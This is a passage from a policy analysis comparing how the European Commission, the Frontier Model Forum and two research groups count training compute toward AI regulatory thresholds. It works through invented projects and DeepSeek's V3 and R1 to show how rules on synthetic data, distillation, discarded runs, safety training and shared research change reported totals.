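Casper and colleagues object to both exclusions as loopholes. Their objection to excluding recomputation is weak, because a developer gains no extra capability by moving work into it, but the amount of compute excluded is large. If the developer in the invented project recalculated every intermediate result, the compute for pre-training and the reinforcement learning updates would rise by a third, from 7.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

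The Frontier Model Forum treats several networks as one model only if the developer has trained them together, at least in part. A chatbot and a separate filter that screens its answers count as two models, even if customers always use them together. By the same logic, the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward the teacher's total, not the student's. The Forum would also accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent, and would have developers report only the best variant of each foundation model every six months.

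The brief has no rule for synthetic data or for the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, so the invented project's total could be anywhere between 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at the top of that range, a 5 percent approximation could lower the reported figure to about 9.7 × 10^24. Several of the brief's rules reduce totals or lighten reporting, which suits the Forum's members, though some also have sound technical reasons. Other rules don't have that effect. For example, the Forum counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, the Forum also counts it as one model with all the resulting computation.

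Erben and colleagues count a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. They call this approach inclusive by default, but it excludes anything that meets neither condition, so in practice a developer needs a reason to include an activity.

The second question is needed because counting only parameter updates can miss nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the program searched through many continuations. Training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the updates would include less than 0.2 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues count the search too, because the games reflected the program's skill at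 the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

The same reasoning applies to the answers that the model in the invented project generates for its own reinforcement learning. It doesn't apply to the synthetic text, because another developer could train on that text just as well. Under the test, the project's compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the answers takes 17 percent of that, so the developer could leave it out of detailed tracking under the study's 20 percent allowance for minor activities.

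The test is harder to apply to distillation. A teacher model can provide "soft labels", its probabilities for every possible next token, instead of a single finished text. Erben and colleagues list producing soft labels as computation that depends on the state of the model in training. But when a teacher labels a fixed set of documents, its probabilities don't depend on what the student has learned, and other students with the same vocabulary could reuse them. The two questions would exclude that computation, although the study's example includes it.

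A similar problem arises with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Discussing Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, Erben and colleagues class the model's own answers as reusable data because the developers generated them before this stage of training began. But they do count the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Whether this compute counts can therefore depend on whether the developer generates the answers in one batch beforehand or continuously during training.

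In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", then lists specific inclusions and exclusions. Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find those 10.

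The exclusions cover public synthetic data and purely diagnostic work, such as testing. They also cover training teacher models and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning. Providers can also leave out research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. The Commission warns that the list may change as technology develops.

The Commission uses this broad count only for the 10^25 threshold. For other models, including those a provider is checking against the 10^23 indicator, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same annex.

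The final text differs in several ways from the draft the European Commission put out for comment in April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). The draft excluded research and small test runs that took place before the main pre-training run, so timing mattered more than what the work contributed. It had no exemption for public synthetic data and no rule on training teacher models. It also presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 percent, as the Forum had proposed, whereas the final text allows a 30 percent margin.

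### Where the schemes conflict

The table compares the four schemes on the five activities that cause the most disagreement.

| | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count | No rule | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | Count unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher | Count | Exclude, by implication | Exclude | Exclude |
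| Discarded runs | Count | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude if only people learn from them |
| Safety work | Exclude if it only reduces risks to society | No rule | No exemption | Exclude testing, count training |
| Open resources | Exclude | No rule | Exclude data, count reused weights | Exclude public synthetic data, count reused weights |

Erben and colleagues depart from EU law by proposing not to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that machine-written text resembles text written by people, which takes no compute to produce, and that auditors can't reliably tell which model produced a given text. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 names synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission follows the recital but exempts public data as a concession to the auditing problem, since synthetic text on the internet may be impossible to distinguish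 from other text.

That explanation makes sense for text a developer finds online, but not for text the developer made itself, because the developer knows where that text came from and has the logs. The annex doesn't separate the two cases, so a developer could publish its synthetic text and remove 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total. The seven principles include a rule on a developer's own recent releases that would prevent this.

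The schemes split differently over whether to count compute used for safety work. The broadest scheme exempts the most, while Erben and colleagues warn against exempting any activity because of its purpose. They argue that safety techniques often also make a model more capable, so exempting them would make the total less consistent. The Commission lets providers leave out safety tests, which don't change the model, but counts anything that updates the model's parameters.

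Suppose that 3 × 10^23 FLOP of the invented project's reinforcement learning updates only taught the model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission would count that compute. If it adopted the exemption that Casper and colleagues propose, the project's total would fall from 1.02 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption of high-impact capabilities would no longer apply.

The disagreement over open resources concerns the distinction between data and weights. Under the Commission's rules, a developer that builds on another model's weights adds the compute used to produce them to its own total, even if it downloaded them for free. Erben and colleagues also count reused weights, but if a developer combines several models, they would normally count only the largest model's compute instead of the sum. Casper and colleagues would count no compute for anything downloaded for free from somebody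 else.

### The same project under each scheme

Under the Commission's rules, the invented project's pre-training and reinforcement learning updates count because they change the parameters, which gives 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The annex doesn't mention the answers that a model generates in reinforcement learning, but they contribute to its capabilities and are a form of private synthetic data, so generating them also counts and brings the total to 9 × 10^24. If the synthetic text is also private, generating it raises the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The annex expressly excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

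It also excludes the discarded runs if their only benefit was what the engineers learned from them. If the developer had instead trained several complete candidates and released the best, it would be less clear whether the rejected ones count. The Commission counts rejected text samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones, and the same could be true of rejected models. Counting the discarded runs would raise the total to 1.42 × 10^25.

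| Scheme | Activities counted | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | Pre-training, reinforcement learning updates | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Frontier Model Forum | As above; answers and synthetic text unclear | 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | Parameter updates and generated answers | 9 × 10^24 |
| European Commission, synthetic text public | Parameter updates and generated answers | 9 × 10^24 |
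| European Commission, synthetic text private | Parameter updates, generated answers, synthetic text | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues | All six activities | 3.42 × 10^25 |

The teacher model's compute accounts for most of the gap between the broadest total and the others. Without it, the total under the seven principles would be 1.42 × 10^25 FLOP. The remaining schemes differ much less, but their differences matter just as much for this project because their totals fall on both sides of the EU threshold. The rule on rejected samples could also determine whether the project exceeds the threshold. If the developer kept a tenth of its synthetic text and counted only that part, the Commission's total would drop from 1.02 × 10^25 to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

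The whole spread in this example comes from missing rules about what to count, not from uncertainty about how much compute the developer used. A regulator can remove nearly all of it by adopting one of the schemes. The Commission has done so in Europe, although the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. The American state laws still leave the choice open, because their definitions don't mention synthetic data, teacher models or discarded runs. Under those laws, the total for a project ten times as large could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10^25 to 3.42 × 10^26 FLOP, which could put it below or above their 10^26 threshold.

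Engineering can't determine which scheme is right, because the schemes serve different purposes. Erben and colleagues want a total that predicts capability and is comparable between companies. Casper and colleagues give more weight to making the total hard to manipulate, and the Forum gives more weight to keeping the burden proportionate. Carbon accountants face the same choice. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes that a distilled model's total include the emissions from running its teacher but not from training it, just as the total for recycled aluminium excludes emissions from the original smelting. The paper gives as one advantage that this rule encourages distillation, which saves energy, but a regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities may not want to encourage distillation.

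A regulator also can't make two schemes equivalent by moving the threshold. Suppose a second developer builds the same model but starts from a free base model and a free teacher, both trained by other companies with the same compute as before. Under the Commission's rules, its total is still 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, because reused weights count and training a teacher doesn't. Under the seven principles, the total falls from 3.42 × 10^25 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the broadest scheme now gives the lowest total. The two developers have equally capable models, but the first used nearly five times as much compute. Whether they should have the same legal duties depends on whether the law is meant to follow the model's capabilities or the developer's resources, which is for legislators and regulators to decide.

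## Which development work stays hard to classify under clear principles?

Even if a regulator adopted the European Commission's principle that providers count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, some development work would still be hard to classify. It may be unclear exactly what the principle's terms cover, one activity may serve several purposes, or whether the compute counts may depend on what the developer would have done otherwise. An extra sentence in the rule or better records would settle many of these cases, but not all.

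### Why clear wording can leave a case open

Legal philosophers have argued about this problem since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart proposed the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart argued that a rule has a core of plain cases, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones around it. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart thought that judges must use discretion in the penumbra and decide somewhat as a legislature would.

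The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that wording alone can't settle even the plain cases. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

English courts faced a similar question in *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't consider a chicken coop a vehicle. The appeal court agreed on the facts but reversed the decision, partly because the law was meant to protect road surfaces, which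 iron wheels damage.

Hart called this feature of legal language "open texture". He took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who wrote in 1945 that most concepts describing the physical world have it, as *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) recounts. However carefully we define such a concept, a new case can turn up that the definition doesn't settle. The European Commission accepts this about training compute, and says in its annex that a precise and exhaustive list of what to count is not feasible because development activities are so varied and change so quickly.

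Fuller's advice to look at the purpose helps only partly. If the law's purpose is to identify the most capable models, work that improved a model should count, whatever the engineers called it. But it may be unclear whether a particular experiment improved the model. Providers also have an argument for reading the rules narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the magistrates in Burr's case may have relied on the principle that a statute should create criminal liability only if it does so unequivocally. The Commission's fines aren't criminal penalties, but they can reach 3 percent of a provider's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider near the threshold could reasonably argue that it shouldn't have to guess which work counts.

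### Discarded runs and failed experiments

Under the Commission's rules, providers count the compute used to generate synthetic data that they later discard, unless the data is public. They can leave out "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded". Each rule is clear, but both can apply to the same work.

Suppose a developer has used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on training. It also generates ten batches of practice problems, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP for each. It rejects the first nine batches and trains on a few problems from the tenth. If the ten batches are one effort, they all count and the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. If the first nine are failed experiments, only the tenth counts and the total is 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

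Ten batches of model-generated data look like one effort if the developer ran the same program each time, and like separate experiments if it redesigned the program for each batch. Engineers often do something in between, such as adjusting the instructions slightly after each batch. The Commission could adopt a rule that all batches generated by the same model for the same purpose count as one effort. That would settle many cases, but even with complete logs, officials would have to judge whether the purpose had stayed the same.

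Discarded training runs are often easier to classify. Sometimes a model's error suddenly rises during training, and the engineers go back to an earlier saved copy and restart with different settings. They lose the parameter updates made since that copy and keep only what they learned from the failure. The published schemes disagree about whether to count the compute used for those updates, but each gives a definite answer.

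Erben and colleagues would leave out compute spent on discarded branches because they see those branches as advancing the field generally, like insights from earlier research. That reason is weak for a company that keeps its experiments secret, since the lessons then help only its own models. A better reason is that counting discarded branches would give a careless developer a higher compute total than a careful one for the same model.

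Selecting the best of several finished candidates is harder to classify. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a common training run and then splits it into four branches. Each branch uses another 4 × 10^23 FLOP to finish training on a different mix of data, and the developer releases the one with the best test scores. The total is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP if the three rejected branches are excluded and 1.06 × 10^25 if they are counted.

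A developer might train four branches of a model and keep only the one with the best test scores. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which might cover the rejected branches. But if software compares the scores and picks the winner, no human learns anything, and the rejected branches are more like rejected text samples, which count. If the developer instead averages the parameters of the four branches, the Commission's rule on combining weights clearly requires it to count all four, even if the averaged model is hardly better than the best branch. A sentence requiring developers to count rejected candidates would supply the missing rule and make the total the same whether the developer selects a branch or averages them.

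The exclusion for "lessons learnt by humans" will become harder to apply as AI systems do more research. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, presented developments in automated AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026. Suppose a developer's AI agents run several hundred small experiments, interpret the results and write a new training recipe, which the engineers approve without studying. Read literally, the exclusion wouldn't apply, because no human learned the lessons.

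Exploratory research is probably excluded because it produces a method rather than part of the model. That reason applies equally when an AI agent finds the method. As with Fuller's truck, the wording and the purpose of the exclusion lead to different answers. The Commission could settle this by saying whether lessons learnt by AI systems count.

It would need another sentence to cover a developer that trains its next model on the agents' research records. The compute the agents used to write those records counts as synthetic data generation if the records stay private. But the Commission's rule mentions only "the forward passes used to generate the data" and doesn't address the experiments that the records describe, which could have used far more compute than the writing.

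### Research shared between models

A regulator that counts research compute also has to decide how to split it when one experiment helps several models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity but don't propose a way to split the compute.

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments in training models to write and test software, and applies the results to three models. Not counting those experiments, it uses 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP on a general assistant, 7.9 × 10^24 on a coding model and 0.9 × 10^24 on a small model that runs on phones.

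The simplest method is to divide the research compute equally, adding 10^24 FLOP to each model's total. Another is to divide it in proportion to each model's own training compute, so the assistant, which accounts for half of the combined training compute, is assigned half of the research compute.

A third method uses the Shapley value. It treats the three models as if they were added to the research project one at a time, and assigns each model the extra compute the project needs when that model is added. A model's Shapley value is the average amount it is assigned over all six possible orders. To calculate it, the developer must estimate how much research compute each model would have needed alone. For example, the coding model might have needed all 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the assistant 1.2 × 10^24 and the phone model 0.6 × 10^24, assuming that research sufficient for one model also covers any model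 that needs less.

The coding model joins first in two of the six orders and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP each time. In one order it joins after only the phone model, which has already paid for 0.6 × 10^24, so it adds 2.4 × 10^24. In the other three the assistant has already joined, so it adds 1.8 × 10^24. Its average is:

(2 × 3.0 + 2.4 + 3 × 1.8) ÷ 6 = 2.3, in units of 10^24 FLOP

The same calculation gives 0.5 × 10^24 for the assistant and 0.2 × 10^24 for the phone model. The table shows each model's total, including its own compute, and also the totals if all the research counts toward every model.

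| Method | Assistant (10^24 FLOP) | Coding model (10^24 FLOP) | Phone model (10^24 FLOP) | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1.9 | None |
| In proportion to own compute | 10.3 | 9.2 | 1.1 | Assistant |
| Shapley value | 9.3 | 10.2 | 1.1 | Coding model |
| Full amount to each | 11.8 | 10.9 | 3.9 | Assistant and coding model |

Nobody disputes how much compute the developer used, yet each method puts a different set of models above the threshold.

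The Shapley value has the strongest theoretical justification, because Shapley proved that it is the only method that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as assigning nothing to a participant that adds nothing to the total. But it relies on estimates of how much compute would have been used in research that never took place, and those estimates can't be checked against logs. If the assistant alone would have needed 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24, its total would rise to 9.9 × 10^24 and the coding model's would fall to 9.6 × 10^24, so neither would exceed the threshold.

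Accountants call this the joint-cost problem. A farmer who raises a sheep gets both wool and mutton, and no fact about the sheep determines how much of its feed went into the wool. The American accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued in two monographs from 1969 and 1974 that most allocations of this kind are "incorrigible", meaning that no evidence could prove them right or wrong. Companies can still choose a method and apply it consistently, but in Thomas's view the resulting figures reflect a convention and don't measure anything.

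Thomas's objection matters less for compute thresholds than for company accounts. In accounts, the shares of a cost must add up to the original cost, or the company would misstate its profits. A compute threshold applies to each model separately, so the shares of compute assigned to different models don't have to add up to the original total. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data already works this way. The compute used to generate the data counts toward every model trained on it, so if three models are trained on the same text, the full amount counts toward each.

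Full counting is reasonable for data if the aim is to measure capability, because each model gets the full benefit of the data. For research, it can give odd results. The phone model's total would more than quadruple, and a company with a long research history would add the compute from its past research to every new model's total. Excluding research that only produces lessons, as the Commission does, avoids the allocation problem but ignores a real source of capability.

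There is no rule for dividing shared compute, but a regulator can supply one by choosing a method, even an arbitrary one. Deciding which models a piece of research helped can still require judgement. For example, an engineer may read an old report on a failed experiment and avoid repeating the mistake two years later. The logs would show how much compute the experiment used, but nobody could say with confidence what the later model would have been like without the experiment.

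### Safety work that also improves a model

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that reduces risks to society without making the model more capable, but Erben and colleagues think the two effects are too hard to separate for such an exemption.

The exemption works well for some mixed activities. Suppose a developer runs a filtering model with 10 billion parameters over 30 trillion tokens of text, scoring each document for both quality and dangerous content in a single pass. At two operations per parameter for each token, the pass takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. All of it counts, because reducing risk wasn't its only purpose. Two separate passes would give the same counted total, since the safety pass would be exempt and the quality pass would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP. So nobody has to decide how much of the combined pass was for safety.

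Training is harder to classify, because a single update to the parameters can change many behaviours. A developer could test whether refusal training also makes a model better at following instructions by training two copies, one with the refusal training and one without, and comparing their scores on capability tests. Until someone runs that comparison, the developer lacks a fact needed to classify the training.

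The comparison will rarely show a difference of exactly zero. For example, the copy with refusal training might score 0.4 points higher at following instructions, with a margin of error of 0.5 points. The exemption sets no minimum gain, so it is unclear whether such a result would disqualify the work. A regulator could settle this by stating a size below which gains don't count.

Deciding what to count as a capability is harder still. A model that admits when it is unsure misleads people less, but it is also more useful to paying customers. Training a model to avoid security flaws in the code it writes may also teach it to recognise flaws in other people's code, which would help an attacker. Two officials with the same test results could reasonably disagree about whether these changes improve safety, capability or both, and more tests wouldn't settle the matter because it is a judgement call.

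Safety tests can also mislead. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of language models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities, and found that many of the safety scores rose with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". Casper and colleagues cite this work as one reason to require a justification that an auditor can check.

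The finding means that a better score on a safety benchmark is weak evidence that the training only reduced risk. The finding doesn't show that safety training generally makes models more capable, because it comes from comparing different models, which vary in many ways besides their safety training. Comparing two copies of a model that differ only in the training under review would give better evidence about that training.

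The Commission doesn't exempt safety training, but it exempts "purely diagnostic processes" such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Suppose an automated red-teaming program uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate attacks, and the developer then trains the model on the 2 percent that succeeded to fix the weaknesses they exposed. The successful attacks are now training data. By the Commission's reasoning about discarded samples, all 4 × 10^23 FLOP would count, because the developer had to generate the failed attacks to find the successful ones.

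If the developer had not fixed the weaknesses, none of this compute would have counted. The developer might also have run the same test anyway, in which case producing the training data took no extra computation. The Commission could exclude data from tests that a developer would have run anyway, but officials would have to judge which tests those were. A simpler rule would exclude all attacks generated for testing, even if the developer later trained on them, but it would give developers a reason to label data generation as testing.

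An exemption for safety training would probably affect few models at present. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1 percent of pre-training. Safety examples are only part of such fine-tuning. With shares this small, the exemption would change the legal result only for a model within about 1 percent of the threshold, well inside the 30 percent margin of error the Commission allows. This favours counting all training, as Erben and colleagues propose, because an exemption would create many disputes and protect little safety work. The argument would weaken if developers moved safety training into large reinforcement learning runs.

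### Data that a model generates during training

Erben and colleagues exclude data that other models could reuse, but it is harder to judge whether data is reusable when a model generates it during its own training. They tried their test on AlphaGo Zero and Tülu 405B.

AlphaGo Zero used about 540 times as much compute searching for each move in its practice games as training on it. Erben and colleagues count the search because they think the games would have been much less useful for training a different model. That is less certain than they suggest, since some earlier Go programs learned from games played by human experts. AlphaGo Zero's later games were of superhuman quality and would probably have taught another program a great deal. Counting the search still seems right because it produced nearly all of the program's skill, and this reason holds whether or not another program could have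 learned from the games.

Erben and colleagues class the pairs of better and worse answers used in Tülu 405B's preference training as reusable, along with the prompts and ratings behind them. The exception is a set of probabilities showing how likely the reference model, a copy of Tülu saved before this stage, was to give each answer. These probabilities are useful only for training Tülu 405B.

Training on the pairs takes six operations per parameter for each token, and calculating the reference model's probabilities takes two more. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 80,000 times as much. The reference model's calculations equal about three millionths of that original training compute, so counting them or leaving them out makes no practical difference.

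Preference training still raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues note that methods that use this little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that may matter for systemic risk. They would therefore let regulators ask developers to count such small activities. Such requests would give officials useful information about the method, but adding 5 × 10^20 FLOP to a total of 4 × 10^25 wouldn't help them assess the risk.

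The information needed to count compute could also be missing, as with Tülu. Its developers based their method on UltraFeedback, a data set that contains answers from 17 models. According to Erben and colleagues, many of those models are closed, and the compute they used is undisclosed. A regulator that decided to count the compute behind such answers would have to rely on estimates.

Reusability matters much more in the reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning. The model attempts each problem many times, so it may generate far more text than it trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every token, generation takes a quarter of this stage's compute. If it trains on only one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every six used for training, or 77 percent of the total.

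Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 6 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning updates, and trains on one generated token in ten. Generation then takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 8.6 × 10^24 without generation and 1.06 × 10^25 with it.

Erben and colleagues' test gives conflicting answers here. The attempts depend on the model's current state, which is a reason to count them. But the developer can save the correct solutions as ordinary text and train other models on them, much as DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach V3, which is a reason to exclude the attempts. The answers conflict because "model-specific inputs" could mean inputs that this model produced or inputs that only this model can use. The study's annex has the same problem, since it counts reinforcement learning loops in which a model's outputs determine its later training data but excludes the computation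 used to generate synthetic data.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited insight into this kind of training and needed more technical detail to give definitive guidance. One missing detail is how reusable the saved answers are. A developer could find this out by training a second model on them and comparing it with one that learned from its own attempts. But a regulator would still have to decide how much reuse is enough to exclude the answers.

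Dropping the reusability test for these answers would be simpler. Once the compute has improved a model, that model's capabilities don't depend on whether others could also benefit from the data. Reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts, which human writing can't replace, so Erben and colleagues' additional argument that synthetic data resembles human writing is weak here. The Commission's general principle avoids the difficulty because its only test is whether the compute contributed to the model's capabilities.

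The Commission's rules leave two gaps here. They exempt public synthetic data, so the developer in the last example might be able to remove 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing the model's attempts. That depends on whether the attempts count as synthetic data or fall only under the general principle, which has no exemption for publication. The Commission could settle this by adding a sentence about reinforcement learning.

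The other gap concerns models that learn to grade their own answers. Providers must count any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, but they can leave out the compute used to train a reward model, "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". If a developer trains one set of parameters both to solve problems and to grade the solutions, the compute used to train it to grade fits both descriptions. Counting that compute would be more consistent with the rest of the annex, because this training changes the model that the developer releases, but the Commission hasn't said which rule takes priority.

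## Should compute inherited from other models count?

Distillation lets a developer improve one model (the student) with compute that went into another (the teacher). The published schemes differ most over how to count that compute. The student's total could include none of the teacher's compute, only the compute the teacher used to produce the training material, or some or all of the compute used to train the teacher.

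### How distillation works

The developer first collects questions or texts. The teacher answers the questions, or gives its probabilities for each next token in the texts. The developer usually throws away answers that are wrong or hard to read. The student then trains on the rest, predicting the teacher's output token by token and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error.

The student needs little compute because the teacher has already done the trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes how it trained both kinds of model. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. In each of 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The company scored each attempt only on whether it had the correct final answer and the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy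 on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

DeepSeek then built R1, partly from R1-Zero's outputs, and distilled it into six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The smaller models trained on about 800,000 finished examples, going through them two or three times. They didn't have to search for solutions, and they could learn from every token.

The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion. For the student with 32 billion parameters, the standard formula gives between 1.7 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for distillation. That student started from a model in the Qwen2.5 family, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Distillation added less than 0.1 percent to that total, yet DeepSeek reports that its students outperformed the versions that the original developers had fine-tuned.

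DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a more controlled comparison. DeepSeek trained two versions of an older model, V2.5, and gave only one of them data derived from R1. The version with R1 data scored 83.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 37.4 percent on programming problems, while the other scored 74.6 and 31.1 percent. Its mathematics answers were about twice as long, so part of the gain may come from using more compute on each answer.

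### Four ways to count a teacher

Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Each student uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, and the teacher uses another 10^24 FLOP to generate each student's training text. The table shows one student's total if the teacher has one, five or 25 students.

| What counts from the teacher | Only student (FLOP) | One of 5 (FLOP) | One of 25 (FLOP) | Teacher training counted across 25 students (FLOP) |
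|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Inference only | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 0 |
| Inference and an equal share of training | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Inference and all training | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |

Counting no inherited compute is the simplest option, but it leaves out compute that the developer used specifically for the student model. A developer near the threshold could do less ordinary pre-training and have a teacher model extensively write, check and rewrite the training text, and none of the teacher's compute would appear in the total.

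Counting inference closes that gap. The European Commission's rules do this when the training text is private, because they count generating the text but not training the teacher. Erben and colleagues also count only inference when a teacher is "frozen", meaning that its parameters no longer change, though they don't count generating text that other models could reuse. When models train each other, they count the training of both. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one model produces fake images and another learns to detect them, and each improves because the other does.

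Generating training data with another model usually takes little compute. DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data, compared with 142,000 to train R1-Zero and R1. A rule that counts only this inference compute is therefore easy to comply with, but it reflects little of what a student model gains from a strong teacher.

Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students counts it once across all of them, although it is counted again if the teacher is also a regulated model with its own total. But each student's total then depends on how many students there are. In the table, each student is over the EU's 10^25 threshold when there are five students and under it when there are 25, even though the student itself is the same. The first student's total would also fall each time the developer trained another, possibly long after the first was released.

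A regulator could divide a teacher's training compute by how much text the teacher wrote for each user, instead of splitting it equally. But a student would then inherit almost none of the compute from a teacher that also serves millions of paying customers. The regulator could also try to divide the compute by benefit, but Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can work out how much a teacher's training improved the data it produced. Even if the gain in the student's test scores were measured, they see no reliable way to convert it into a number of operations. This is the joint-cost problem again, and a regulator could only settle it by convention.

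Casper and colleagues propose counting all of the teacher's training, to close what they call the "distillation loophole". This counts the same operations many times, so training that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP contributes 5 × 10^26 in the last column. As with shared research, the totals don't need to add up, so the repeated counting isn't a serious objection in itself. The more serious problem is that the total stops tracking the student's capability. R1's smallest student has 1.5 billion parameters, and under full counting its total would be at least as large as R1's own. If a teacher exceeded 10^26 FLOP, every student its developer trained from it, however small, would count as a frontier model.

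The loophole is also less attractive to a developer that wants only one model. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, estimated how well students perform for a given compute budget. They found that distillation beat ordinary pre-training, up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size, if the teacher already existed or would serve many students. A developer that would have to train a teacher for a single student did better to train the student directly. Their comparison is with pre-training, so it may not carry over to short fine-tuning of the kind R1's students received. Still, it suggests that few developers would train a teacher purely to hide compute. More likely, a company would want a large model anyway and use it to produce capable small ones with little extra compute.

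### The case of DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Casper and colleagues' main example of the loophole is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported budget of about $6 million leaves out R1. They argue that such narrow accounting can mask "large hidden costs", but DeepSeek's own numbers suggest that R1's training was not a large hidden cost.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training the base model, V3-Base, and extending it to longer texts took 2.783 million of those hours. Post-training, the stage in which V3 learned from R1, took only 5,000.

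R1 was built on V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper puts the additional work at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, including R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data. Anyone who adds R1's entire training compute to V3's therefore counts the base model twice.

| What counts toward V3 | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 as reported | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| V3 and R1, with the shared base counted once | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |
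| V3 and R1, with the shared base counted twice | 5,718,000 | $11.44 million |

Properly including R1 raises the total by 5 percent. The choice wouldn't have affected V3's status in Europe either. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate of operations per hour, the three rows come to 3.4, 3.6 and 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, all below the 10^25 threshold.

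The JRC study by Erben and colleagues cites an outside estimate that about 20 percent of R1's compute went into post-training. That figure is too high, since DeepSeek's table implies that post-training took 5 percent of the chip-hours.

Counting the base once doesn't remove every difficulty, because R1 also learned from V3. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1, had V3 rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form, and used V3 to judge whether some answers were correct. If each model's total includes the whole of its teacher's total, the definitions go in a circle:

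V3's total = V3's own compute + R1's total

R1's total = R1's own compute + V3's total

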